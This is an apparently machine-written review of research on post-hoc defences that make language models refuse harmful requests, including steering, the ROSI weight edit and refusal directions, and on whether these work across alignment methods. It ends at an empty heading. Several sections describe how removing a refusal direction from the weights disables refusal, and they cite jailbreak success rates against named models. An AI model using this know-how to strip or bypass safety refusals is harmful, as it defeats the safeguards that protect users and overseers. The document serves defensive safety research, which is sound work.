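# Post-hoc defences that make language models refuse harmful requests, and whether one defence works across alignment methods

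## What is a post-hoc safety defence, and when is it independent of how a model was aligned?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text, which leaves it able to answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones. Further training, called alignment, teaches it among other things to refuse harmful requests. The model does not learn to refuse all of them, and it will often comply when given a jailbreak, which is a prompt or other input designed to make an aligned model comply with a harmful request. A post-hoc safety defence is a measure added after alignment training to strengthen refusal, or to restore it where it has weakened.

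Models learn to refuse harmful requests through several training methods, and a defence that worked regardless of the method would be more useful than one that had to be redesigned for each. Whether any defence does so depends on where it acts and on how we define "regardless of the method".

### Where a defence can act

Suppose a user types "How do I build a bomb?" into a chat service. Before the text reaches the model, the operator can block it with a filter, which is a classifier outside the model, or place extra wording around it. The model then turns the tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer's computation depends on the weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and a defender who holds the weights can edit them before the service opens. The vectors that the layers produce for this request are the activations. A defender can leave the weights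 alone and add something to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a decoding rule picks the next token from those scores. A defence at this stage can raise the scores of words that begin a refusal, or check a partial answer and go back a few words. Once the answer is complete, another classifier can inspect it before the user sees anything.

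Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort training-free alignment methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Weight edits fall outside that scheme because they are made before any request arrives. Defences that only read and rewrite the input and output text can be used through a commercial interface, whereas steering and weight edits need access to the model itself.

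The usual reasons for adding a defence after alignment are practical. Retraining takes computing time and labelled data, and Pan and colleagues add that it can overwrite knowledge from the original training. Many defenders have no choice, because a company that rents a model cannot reach its weights, and one that downloads the weights seldom gets the alignment data with them. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Safety Context Injection* that retraining may not keep pace with new jailbreaks. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used 20,000 prompts to teach refusal by supervised training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, computed a weight edit from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts without any training, though the edit only strengthens a refusal that the model already has. Newer fine-tuning methods need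 less computation because they update only a small add-on to the model, but they do not solve the shortage of data or the lack of access.

### How models learn to refuse

Supervised safety tuning (SFT, from "supervised fine-tuning") trains the model to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. For a prompt *x* and an example answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss, in the form that *OpenRLHF* (2024), a description of a training framework, gives it, is

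$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Training adjusts the weights θ so that each token of the example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The method needs demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The loss has no term that makes bad answers less probable. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model only on answers people had preferred, the probability of the rejected answers also rose.

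Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in that missing comparison. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model *r*, learns to give the preferred answer *y_w* a higher score than the rejected answer *y_l*, by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model π_θ then writes answers of its own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts it to maximise

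$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises drift from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with rankings to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning. They told their labellers to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. A model trained with RLHF has therefore learned to refuse only to the extent that the rankings favoured refusals.

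Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to the RLHF objective above ties the reward to the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's. Substituting that ratio for the reward gives a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

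$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here *g*(*y*) is the logarithm of that ratio for an answer *y*, log π_θ(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*). It is positive when training has made *y* more probable than it was under the reference model. For the bomb question, *y_w* would be a refusal and *y_l* a set of instructions. The two models are normally identical when training starts, so *g* is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the instructions, and the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. Training needs a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, and a frozen copy of the reference model.

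RLHF and DPO normally start from an SFT model and also use it as the reference model, so a comparison of DPO with SFT usually compares SFT followed by DPO with SFT alone. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues introduced, is an exception. It adds to the SFT loss a penalty on the odds of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, so it needs preference pairs but no reference model or earlier SFT stage.

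### The residual stream

Steering and weight edits both rely on one feature of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Writing *x* for that vector at token *i* and layer *l*, Abu Shairah and colleagues give the two additions that a layer makes:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

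The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. As its last step, each block multiplies its internal result by a matrix, *W_O* for attention and *W*_out for the MLP, and writes the product to the stream. Each layer therefore writes to the stream through these two matrices.

A refusal direction is a vector *u* that makes the model refuse when it is strengthened in the residual stream. Steering adds α*u* to the stream during a run, where α sets the strength. A weight edit can have a similar effect by replacing *W*_out, a matrix that writes to the stream, with *W*_out + *uv*ᵀ for some second vector *v*. Given an internal result *h*, the edited matrix writes *W*_out*h* + (*v*ᵀ*h*)*u*, the old output plus a multiple of *u*. The steering term has a fixed size, while the size of the edit's added term depends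 on *h* and therefore on the request.

### Three meanings of independence

A defence can be called independent of the alignment method if a defender can apply it without knowing how the model was trained. This claim needs much weaker evidence than the other two. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a "self-reminder" that wraps the user's question in an instruction to respond responsibly and sends the combined text to ChatGPT. Someone can write the wrapper without knowing anything about ChatGPT's training, but this doesn't show whether the reminder works equally well on models trained differently.

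A stronger claim is that the same procedure works when repeated on each model. We call this a refitted intervention, because each model gets its own vector, edit or probe. Abu Shairah and colleagues did this with nine aligned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, computing a separate direction for each. The share of harmful requests refused rose in all nine, by 0.2 to 18.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the procedure works on a range of models, but weaker evidence that it works across alignment methods, because the nine models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and any of these could mask or mimic an effect of the alignment method. A cleaner test holds the original model fixed and varies only the alignment training.

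The most demanding claim is that the same fitted defence works unchanged on different models. Filters come closest to meeting it. The lightweight version of the defence that Xu and colleagues propose puts a small guard model in front of the protected model, and they report fewer successful attacks across four protected models, some of them base models and some trained for long reasoning. A guard can move between models because all of them take text as input. A steering vector is a list of coordinates in one model's residual stream, so it cannot be applied to a model whose stream has a different width. Even when the widths match, the same coordinates may not mean the same thing in models from separate training runs. Reusing vectors and edits is therefore realistic mainly among models that descend from a common ancestor.

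Even a guard that never changes can have effects that depend on the model it protects. The guard of Xu and colleagues either blocks a request, in which case the protected model plays no part, or forwards it with a written risk report in front. The response to a forwarded request depends on the protected model, and a model with a weak tendency to refuse may answer despite the warning.

A defence can depend on how strongly a model was aligned even when it does not depend on the alignment method. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried their edit on four Dolphin models, which had been deliberately trained to ignore safety. Applying the edit directly made matters worse in three of the four. One model's refusal rate fell from 50.0% to 33.6%, because the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts no longer pointed towards refusal. The researchers then computed the direction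 while a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the conversation) told the model to reject harmful requests, and removed the prompt afterwards. With this change, the same model's refusal rate reached 86.0%. The procedure needed a refusal signal to amplify, but no information about how the model had been trained.

How firmly a model refuses is hard to separate from how it was aligned, since some methods produce firmer refusal than others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) applied alignment methods to a single SFT checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and found that PPO and DPO ranked highest on safety and ORPO ranked lowest of the methods applied. Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO only with SFT and found ORPO much safer. With no defence added, attacks from one benchmark succeeded on 34.3% of requests to an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B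 and 1.2% of requests to its ORPO version. A defence that cut the first figure by twenty percentage points could cut the second by at most 1.2. That difference would look like dependence on the alignment method, but it would only reflect how often attacks succeeded before the defence was added.

### Measuring safety and its price

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and researchers often measure it on plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Neither rate can replace the other, because a model that refuses plain harmful requests may still answer them when they are jailbroken. Before any edit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 95.8% of the plain harmful instructions that Abu Shairah and colleagues gave it, but 90.7% of the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection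 of jailbreaks, succeeded against it.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a test of a defence must also measure over-refusal. This is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The standard test is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of Gemma-2-9B with ORPO that resisted every attack in the StrongREJECT benchmark but refused 31.6% of the XSTest prompts. Some researchers instead measure compliance with ordinary instructions, but this test is much easier, and a defence can pass it and still fail XSTest.

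A defence can also reduce a model's general ability, which is usually measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. Nguyen and colleagues used only 200 of its questions. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is enough to hide a modest loss of ability.

Testing a defence also requires a judge to label each answer as a refusal, as harmful, or as neither. The simplest judge looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) describe a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and replied with a warning about poisoning. Phrase matching recorded a successful jailbreak because the warning contained no stock phrase.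 In their tests, the method also counted every incoherent answer as a success, which is a serious flaw when the defence under test is a steering vector strong enough to garble the model's output.

Using another language model as the judge removes that error but introduces others. Davis and colleagues asked three small models whether the response complied with the request, yes or no, and the reported success rate for one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. Part of that spread may come from the attack, since they reran it for each judge.

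A classifier can label text accurately and still fail to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 labels text as safe or unsafe, and a refusal is safe text, so it doesn't detect needless refusals. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to measure over-refusal in an SFT version of Gemma-2-9B, they got 0.0%, while phrase matching on the same model gave 36.0%. They therefore used Llama Guard 3 for attack success and phrase matching for over-refusal. Phrase matching can also mislead when a defence changes how a model declines. If the defended model gives warnings where it used to apologise, its measured over-refusal will fall even though it refuses as many harmless questions as before.

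## Do different alignment methods leave the same refusal mechanism in a model?

Steering and weight edits act on the mechanism that makes a model refuse, so they can work across alignment methods only if those methods produce similar mechanisms. If an intervention is refitted to each model, the models only need to have some refusal direction, but their directions must be similar for one model's vector to work in another. Many kinds of aligned model do have a refusal direction. There is less evidence that differently trained models share the same one, and most of it comes from models that differ in more than their alignment method.

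### Computing a refusal direction

The standard way to find a refusal direction is called difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

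Here *x* is the residual stream for prompt *t* at token position *i* and layer *l*. Suppose the stream had two coordinates instead of several thousand. Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and *r* is the difference between them, (3, 4). Adding *r* to the harmless activation (1, 1) moves it to (4, 5), among the harmful ones.

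To remove the direction, the researcher first scales it to length one, which gives *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8), and then subtracts from each activation its component along *r̂*:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

The harmful mean (5, 6) has a component of 7.8, and the harmless mean (2, 2) has a component of 2.8. Removing these components leaves both means at the same point, (0.32, −0.24). The two sets of prompts then no longer differ on average, though individual prompts may still differ in other ways.

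Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave a candidate direction for every layer and each token of the fixed text that follows the user's instruction. For each model, they kept the direction that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added.

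Removing the chosen direction at every layer sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, from 95% to 1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. Removal changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, by at most two percentage points in any of the 13 models, so refusal apparently depended on something narrow enough to remove without much other damage.

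The 13 models included both main kinds of alignment. Arditi and colleagues classed the six Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the seven Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 models as aligned by preference optimisation. They found a usable refusal direction in every model, which suggests that an intervention refitted to each model could work with either method. But they put each model family entirely under one method, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the family.

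One of their own results shows how easily other differences between models can be mistaken for an effect of the alignment method. After they edited the weights to remove refusal, 79.2% of harmful requests succeeded against Qwen 7B and 22.6% against Llama-2 7B when both models ran with their default system prompts. Without those prompts, the figures were 74.8% and 79.9%, so the first gap is weak evidence that preference training makes refusal harder to remove. Nguyen and colleagues avoid confusing alignment method with model family by training the same base models with SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning, and ORPO.

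Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect and may not describe what it represents. The vector could represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. This distinction matters to a defender when the link between harm and refusal is broken, as it was in the Dolphin models.

### What the base model already contains

A base model, which has had no alignment training, seldom refuses anything, but its activations may still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested this in four pairs of base and chat models by measuring the cosine similarity between the chat model's refusal direction and the base model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Alignment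 training therefore seems to work at least partly by connecting an existing representation to refusal, and different methods applied to the same base model would start with the same representation.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, got a less encouraging result when they computed the refusal direction from the base model itself. They compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a Tulu 3 version with only supervised tuning, and Meta's Instruct model, which had been through all of Meta's alignment training. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two models' directions.

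Both findings can be true because harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic and tone as well as in harmfulness, and a base model's mean difference may mostly reflect topic and tone. For example, a mean difference of (10, 1) is almost perpendicular to a refusal direction of (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.1, yet the harmful prompts still score higher on the second coordinate on average. A chat model's refusal direction can therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base model, even though computing the difference in means there would not produce that direction.

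Du and colleagues then tested each direction in the other models. They added it while the model answered 100 harmless prompts and removed it for 100 harmful ones. The table gives the share of prompts refused. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of the answer.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmless prompts, direction added | Harmful prompts, direction removed |
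|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 1% | 21% |
| Base | base | 59% | 17% |
| SFT | no intervention | 1% | 99% |
| SFT | SFT | 100% | 79% |
| SFT | base | 85% | 99% |
| Instruct | no intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct | base | 8% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction caused many refusals in the SFT model but very few in the Instruct model. Removing it had almost no effect on either. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions have limited "forward transfer" from a base model to the aligned models trained from it, and they found the same in a small Qwen model and in Gemma-2-9B. By contrast, the base model's direction for separating true statements from false ones steered the aligned models about as well as their own truth directions did.

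The transfer from SFT to Instruct worked much better. It is also more relevant to reuse across alignment methods, because two organisations trained the models separately from the same base, the Tulu SFT model with supervised tuning alone and the Instruct model with further stages. Adding the SFT direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless prompts. Removing it cut refusal of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, though removing the Instruct model's own direction cut it to 1%.

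Adding a direction tests whether later layers respond to it by producing a refusal, while removing it tests whether refusal depends on it. A defender who wants to strengthen refusal needs adding the direction to work, and the SFT direction transferred almost perfectly when added. But this result comes from a single pair of models, and a vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests is far from a usable defence.

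### How the direction changes during alignment

Most developers publish only the finished model, which makes it hard to see what each stage of training contributed, but OLMo-2's developers released checkpoints from every stage. Labunets (2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*) followed the one-billion-parameter version from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as mathematics exercises. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed a refusal direction from 60 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, then measured how much removing it reduced refusal.

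The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. The SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly every harmful prompt. From SFT onwards, the directions stayed close to the final model's, so the later stages seem to have kept the direction that SFT established. But removing the direction reduced refusals less at the SFT checkpoint than after DPO. Similarly, with their own directions removed, the Llama SFT model still refused 79% of harmful prompts, while the Instruct model refused 1%. In both families, models with only supervised tuning appear to depend less on a single direction than models with further training.

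Labunets points out that the checkpoints also differ in their data and training history, so DPO may not be what concentrated refusal in one direction. The DPO checkpoint was trained from the SFT checkpoint, so the three checkpoints do not represent alternative ways of aligning a model, and some similarity between the SFT and DPO directions is expected. A harder test would compare two models that learned to refuse separately, one through SFT and the other through ORPO.

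### Why refusal concentrates in few directions

Labunets also offers an explanation for why so much of refusal lies along one direction: the refusals in the training data tend to begin with the same words. Consider the first token *s* of a refusal, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry". The supervised loss for that token is −log *p*(*s*). Its gradient with respect to the last-layer activation *h* is

$$\nabla_h\big[-\log p(s)\big] = Wp - w_s,$$

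where *p* is the vector of the model's current token probabilities, *W* is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and *w_s* is the column of *W* that belongs to token *s*. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards *w_s*. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt in the training set gives a push towards the same vector, whatever the prompt is about.

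DPO should behave similarly, since the gradient of log *p*(*s*) − log *p*(*c*) is *w_s* − *w_c*, where *c* is the first token of the rejected answer. If the preferred answers all start with "I" and the rejected ones all start with "Sure", the first-token gradient again points in the same direction for every pair. The wording of the refusals may therefore shape the mechanism as much as the choice between SFT and DPO does. Two methods could end up with similar directions just because they were trained on the same stock refusals.

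To measure concentration, Labunets uses the stable rank of a matrix *M*:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}.$$

A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along the matrix's strongest direction. It is 1 if every row points the same way and 8 if the rows spread equally over eight perpendicular directions.

Now write the first tokens of *N* refusals as a table with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, putting a 1 in the column of the token that the refusal begins with and 0 elsewhere. The squared entries add up to *N*. The strongest direction belongs to the most common token and accounts for as many of them as there are refusals that begin with it. The stable rank is therefore

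$$\text{sr} = \frac{1}{\text{largest first-token frequency}}.$$

If 80 of 100 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Eight equally common openings would give 8.

This formula describes the training targets, and only experiments can show whether the same concentration appears in the model's activations. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, Labunets took the activations for 60 harmful prompts, subtracted the mean activation for harmless prompts, and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3. One small training step on refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, most clearly at a middle layer. A step on compliant answers or random English words moved it the opposite way.

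The account also suggests that training a model on refusals with varied first tokens could make refusal harder to remove deliberately. Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal numbers, and compared the resulting models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied first tokens, the stable rank of the activations rose, and removing a single direction reduced refusal less. The experiment covered one small model and an attack on one direction, and Labunets does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defence. The measure also requires training, so it is more useful to the developer who aligns a model than to someone who receives the finished weights.

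Stable ranks above 1 imply that refusal isn't strictly one-dimensional. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Wenbo Pan and others) as evidence that several directions in the residual stream govern safety behaviour. Labunets likewise cites earlier findings that refusal spans several independent directions. The 2024 claim of a single direction therefore needs qualifying. One direction can be enough to cause refusal, and in some models refusal nearly disappears without it, but it may not be the whole mechanism. A steering defence can still work with one direction because it only has to cause refusal, whereas a defence that tries to protect the mechanism from removal has to cover any other directions involved.

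### Supervised tuning, DPO and unlearning compared

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared alignment methods on small transformers trained on an artificial language, which allowed tighter control than natural language. Each input combines an operation with something to perform it on, representing pairs such as "design" and "bicycle" or "design" and "bomb". Only the combination determines whether the input is unsafe. Once the models had learned to carry out the operations, the researchers trained them to answer unsafe inputs with a special null token, using supervised safety tuning, DPO, or unlearning, which rewards the preferred answer and penalises the unsafe one.

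Jain and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning all produced the same kind of change in a model. Activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. They traced the separation to the change in the MLP weights, Δ*W*, which acted strongly on unsafe inputs and barely at all on safe ones. The output of Δ*W* lay mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used.

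They also scaled the weight change Δ*W* up or down by replacing the original weights *W* with *W* + αΔ*W*. For the model with supervised tuning, using an α above 1, which makes a larger change than training did, increased resistance to jailbreaks and preserved performance on safe inputs. Supervised tuning therefore seems to change the weights in a suitable way but not by enough, so the methods would differ largely in strength. If that holds in real models, a procedure that amplifies refusal should work after any of the three methods and help most after supervised tuning.

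Under all the methods, successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so Δ*W* had little effect on them. Amplifying the refusal mechanism therefore gives limited protection against these attacks. However, attacks were harder to construct against DPO and unlearning than against supervised tuning.

The artificial setting may exaggerate how alike the methods are. After safety training, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs on the measure that Jain and colleagues used, against 12% for safe inputs. Every unsafe input had the same null token as its target, which is the extreme case of the repetition that Labunets describes, and real refusals vary more. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but there they compared released chat models with their base models, so only the small transformers provide a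 comparison between methods.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual neurons that safety depends on. A neuron here is one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with SFT on ordinary conversations, then with DPO on preferences for harmless answers. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two checkpoints. Then, as the SFT model generated answers, they replaced the activations of its top 20,000 neurons at every token with those from the DPO model.

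Those neurons made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, depending on the model. Overwriting them gave the SFT model over 90% of the DPO model's safety on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, while overwriting the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. The recovery was less complete on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. There, the Llama-2 SFT model had a harm score of 5.0 and the DPO model −11.0 (lower is safer). Overwriting brought the SFT model to −8.0, closing about 81% of the gap.

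The same procedure also made base models safer, which had received neither SFT nor DPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons exist before alignment and that models learn to use them during alignment training. This fits Arditi and colleagues' evidence that base models already represent something like the refusal direction, and is another reason to expect similar mechanisms in models that share a base.

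The experiment can't show that SFT and DPO teach refusal through the same neurons, because only the DPO stage used safety data. The fine-tuning also only rescaled MLP activations, so the search could hardly have found a safety mechanism anywhere else in the model. Chen and colleagues note that full fine-tuning might give different results.

### Whether safety has a place of its own in the weights

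Chen and colleagues also trained models with DPO on preferences for helpful answers and found that many of the safety neurons mattered for helpfulness too. When they copied the shared neurons' values from the helpful version of Llama-2 into the safe version, the safe version became more helpful and less safe. A defence that adjusts these neurons for safety may therefore also change how the model answers ordinary requests.

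Ponkshe and colleagues investigated whether any part of a model's weights affects only safety. Some defences assume this is the case. They compute the difference between the aligned and base weights, take the directions in which it is largest, and preserve these as a "safety subspace" during later fine-tuning. If this subspace is specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should interact with it differently from useful fine-tuning.

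To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned Llama and Qwen models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the top half of the directions gave 55% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 53% for a random subspace of the same size. The harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.92 for the safety subspace and 1.74 for the random one. The safety subspace made both kinds of training more effective, so it seems to contain directions in which the model is easy to change for any purpose.

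Removing the subspace was no more selective. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and then removed the part of the weight change in the subspace, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. Harmful training and alignment training push safety in opposite directions, so their weight changes should share a safety subspace if one exists. But the harmful changes overlapped more with the mathematics changes than with the alignment changes.

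Ponkshe and colleagues repeated these weight tests on a Llama-3.2-1B model that they had aligned with DPO alone, using 10,000 examples from a safety preference dataset, and again found no separable safety subspace. The entanglement of safety with general ability is therefore not specific to one alignment method. This does not show that different methods leave the same refusal mechanism, because two different mechanisms could each be entangled with general ability.

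Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate safety subspace in the activations, but this does not necessarily contradict the work on refusal directions. They compared the broad sets of directions that account for most of the variation in the activations. One refusal direction among thousands would barely affect that comparison, even if adding it made the model refuse every request. They also recorded activations at the last token of the answer, while Arditi and colleagues recorded them just before the answer begins, when the model is about to refuse or comply.

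Ponkshe and colleagues regard the two sets of results as compatible. Steering experiments show that a particular checkpoint has directions to which refusal is highly sensitive, but not that those directions serve only safety or stay in place when the weights change. A refitted steering vector can work without either property, because the defender computes it on the checkpoint it will protect and can measure its side effects there. Both properties are necessary for a defence that takes a safety subspace from one model's weights and relies on it after further training or in another model.

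## How can editing a model's weights make it refuse harmful requests?

A defender who edits a model's weights must choose which parameters to change and by how much. *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), an early example, changed a small subset of parameters using no more computation than running the model requires. The edit cut toxicity by up to 90.0% on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity test. This showed that a small edit can greatly change a model's behaviour, although toxic language is a different problem from compliance with harmful requests. Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI; Abu Shairah and colleagues, August 2025) targets refusal directly and is simple enough to work through by hand.

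### Rank-one safety injection

ROSI starts from a refusal direction, computed by difference in means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues pick the layer whose direction works best on a validation set and scale that direction to length one, which gives *s*. They then change every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\, \bar{w}^{\top}.$$

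Here *w̄* is the mean of the rows of *W*, and α sets the strength. This is a weight edit of the form *W* + *uv*ᵀ, known as a rank-one change, so an input *x* gives the old output plus a multiple of *s*:

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha(\bar{w}\cdot x)\, s.$$

Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and α = 0.1. The rows are (1, 2) and (3, 0), so *w̄* = (2, 1). For the input (1, 1), *w̄*·*x* is 3 and the edit adds 0.3 along *s*, towards refusal. For the input (−1, 0), *w̄*·*x* is −2 and the edit adds −0.2, which pushes the model away from refusal.

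Because *w̄* is the average row, *w̄*·*x* equals the average coordinate of the original output *Wx*. In the example, *Wx* is (3, 3) for the first input and (−1, −3) for the second, with averages of 3 and −2. This average does not measure how harmful the request is. Abu Shairah and colleagues reason that the edit steers an average input towards refusal, but *w̄*·*x* could be positive or negative even for an average input. A model also has at least two such matrices in every layer, and some may push towards refusal while others push away. Only tests can therefore show whether the edit makes the model safer.

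The ROSI paper reports tests on nine aligned models, using 550 plain harmful instructions, several sets of jailbreaks and 512 ordinary instructions. The table gives results for five of the models before and after the edit.

| Model | Harmful instructions refused | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3% → 99.5% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
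| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% → 99.6% | 93.7% → 61.5% | 99.6% → 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

Most of the models refused nearly all plain harmful instructions even before the edit, so the jailbreak results are more informative. The edit reduced successful attacks on every model in the table, although more than a third still succeeded against the Yi and Qwen models. The side effects were largest in the smallest model, which refused or otherwise failed to follow about one ordinary instruction in twelve. The edit had little effect on general knowledge, changing MMLU accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in each of the nine models.

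There are no XSTest results, so over-refusal may be higher than these figures suggest. The refusal figures come from Llama Guard 3 and may include safe answers that were not refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not compare *s* with a random direction of the same length, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the refusal direction. This matters because the size of the push is not inherently tied to harm.

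The edit also raised the refusal rate in all four "uncensored" Dolphin models when the researchers computed the direction under a system prompt that demanded refusals. The rate rose from 23.5% to 46.0% in the smallest model (one billion parameters) and from 64.4% to 92.0% in the largest (24 billion). In an eight-billion-parameter Llama version, it rose from 65.8% to 100%. Computing the direction without the system prompt still raised that model's rate to 88.9%, perhaps because its uncensoring had left part of the refusal signal intact.

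Jailbreaks easily got around the restored refusals. After the edit, the eight-billion-parameter model refused every plain harmful instruction, but 82.3% of the attacks in a jailbreak set called DAN still succeeded, down from 90.3%.

Defenders should not use the system prompt on every model. In the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, editing the weights with a direction computed under the prompt left 16.0% of WildJailbreak attacks successful, slightly more than with no edit. A defender therefore needs to test first whether the model still refuses harmful requests without the system prompt.

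### Choosing which components to edit

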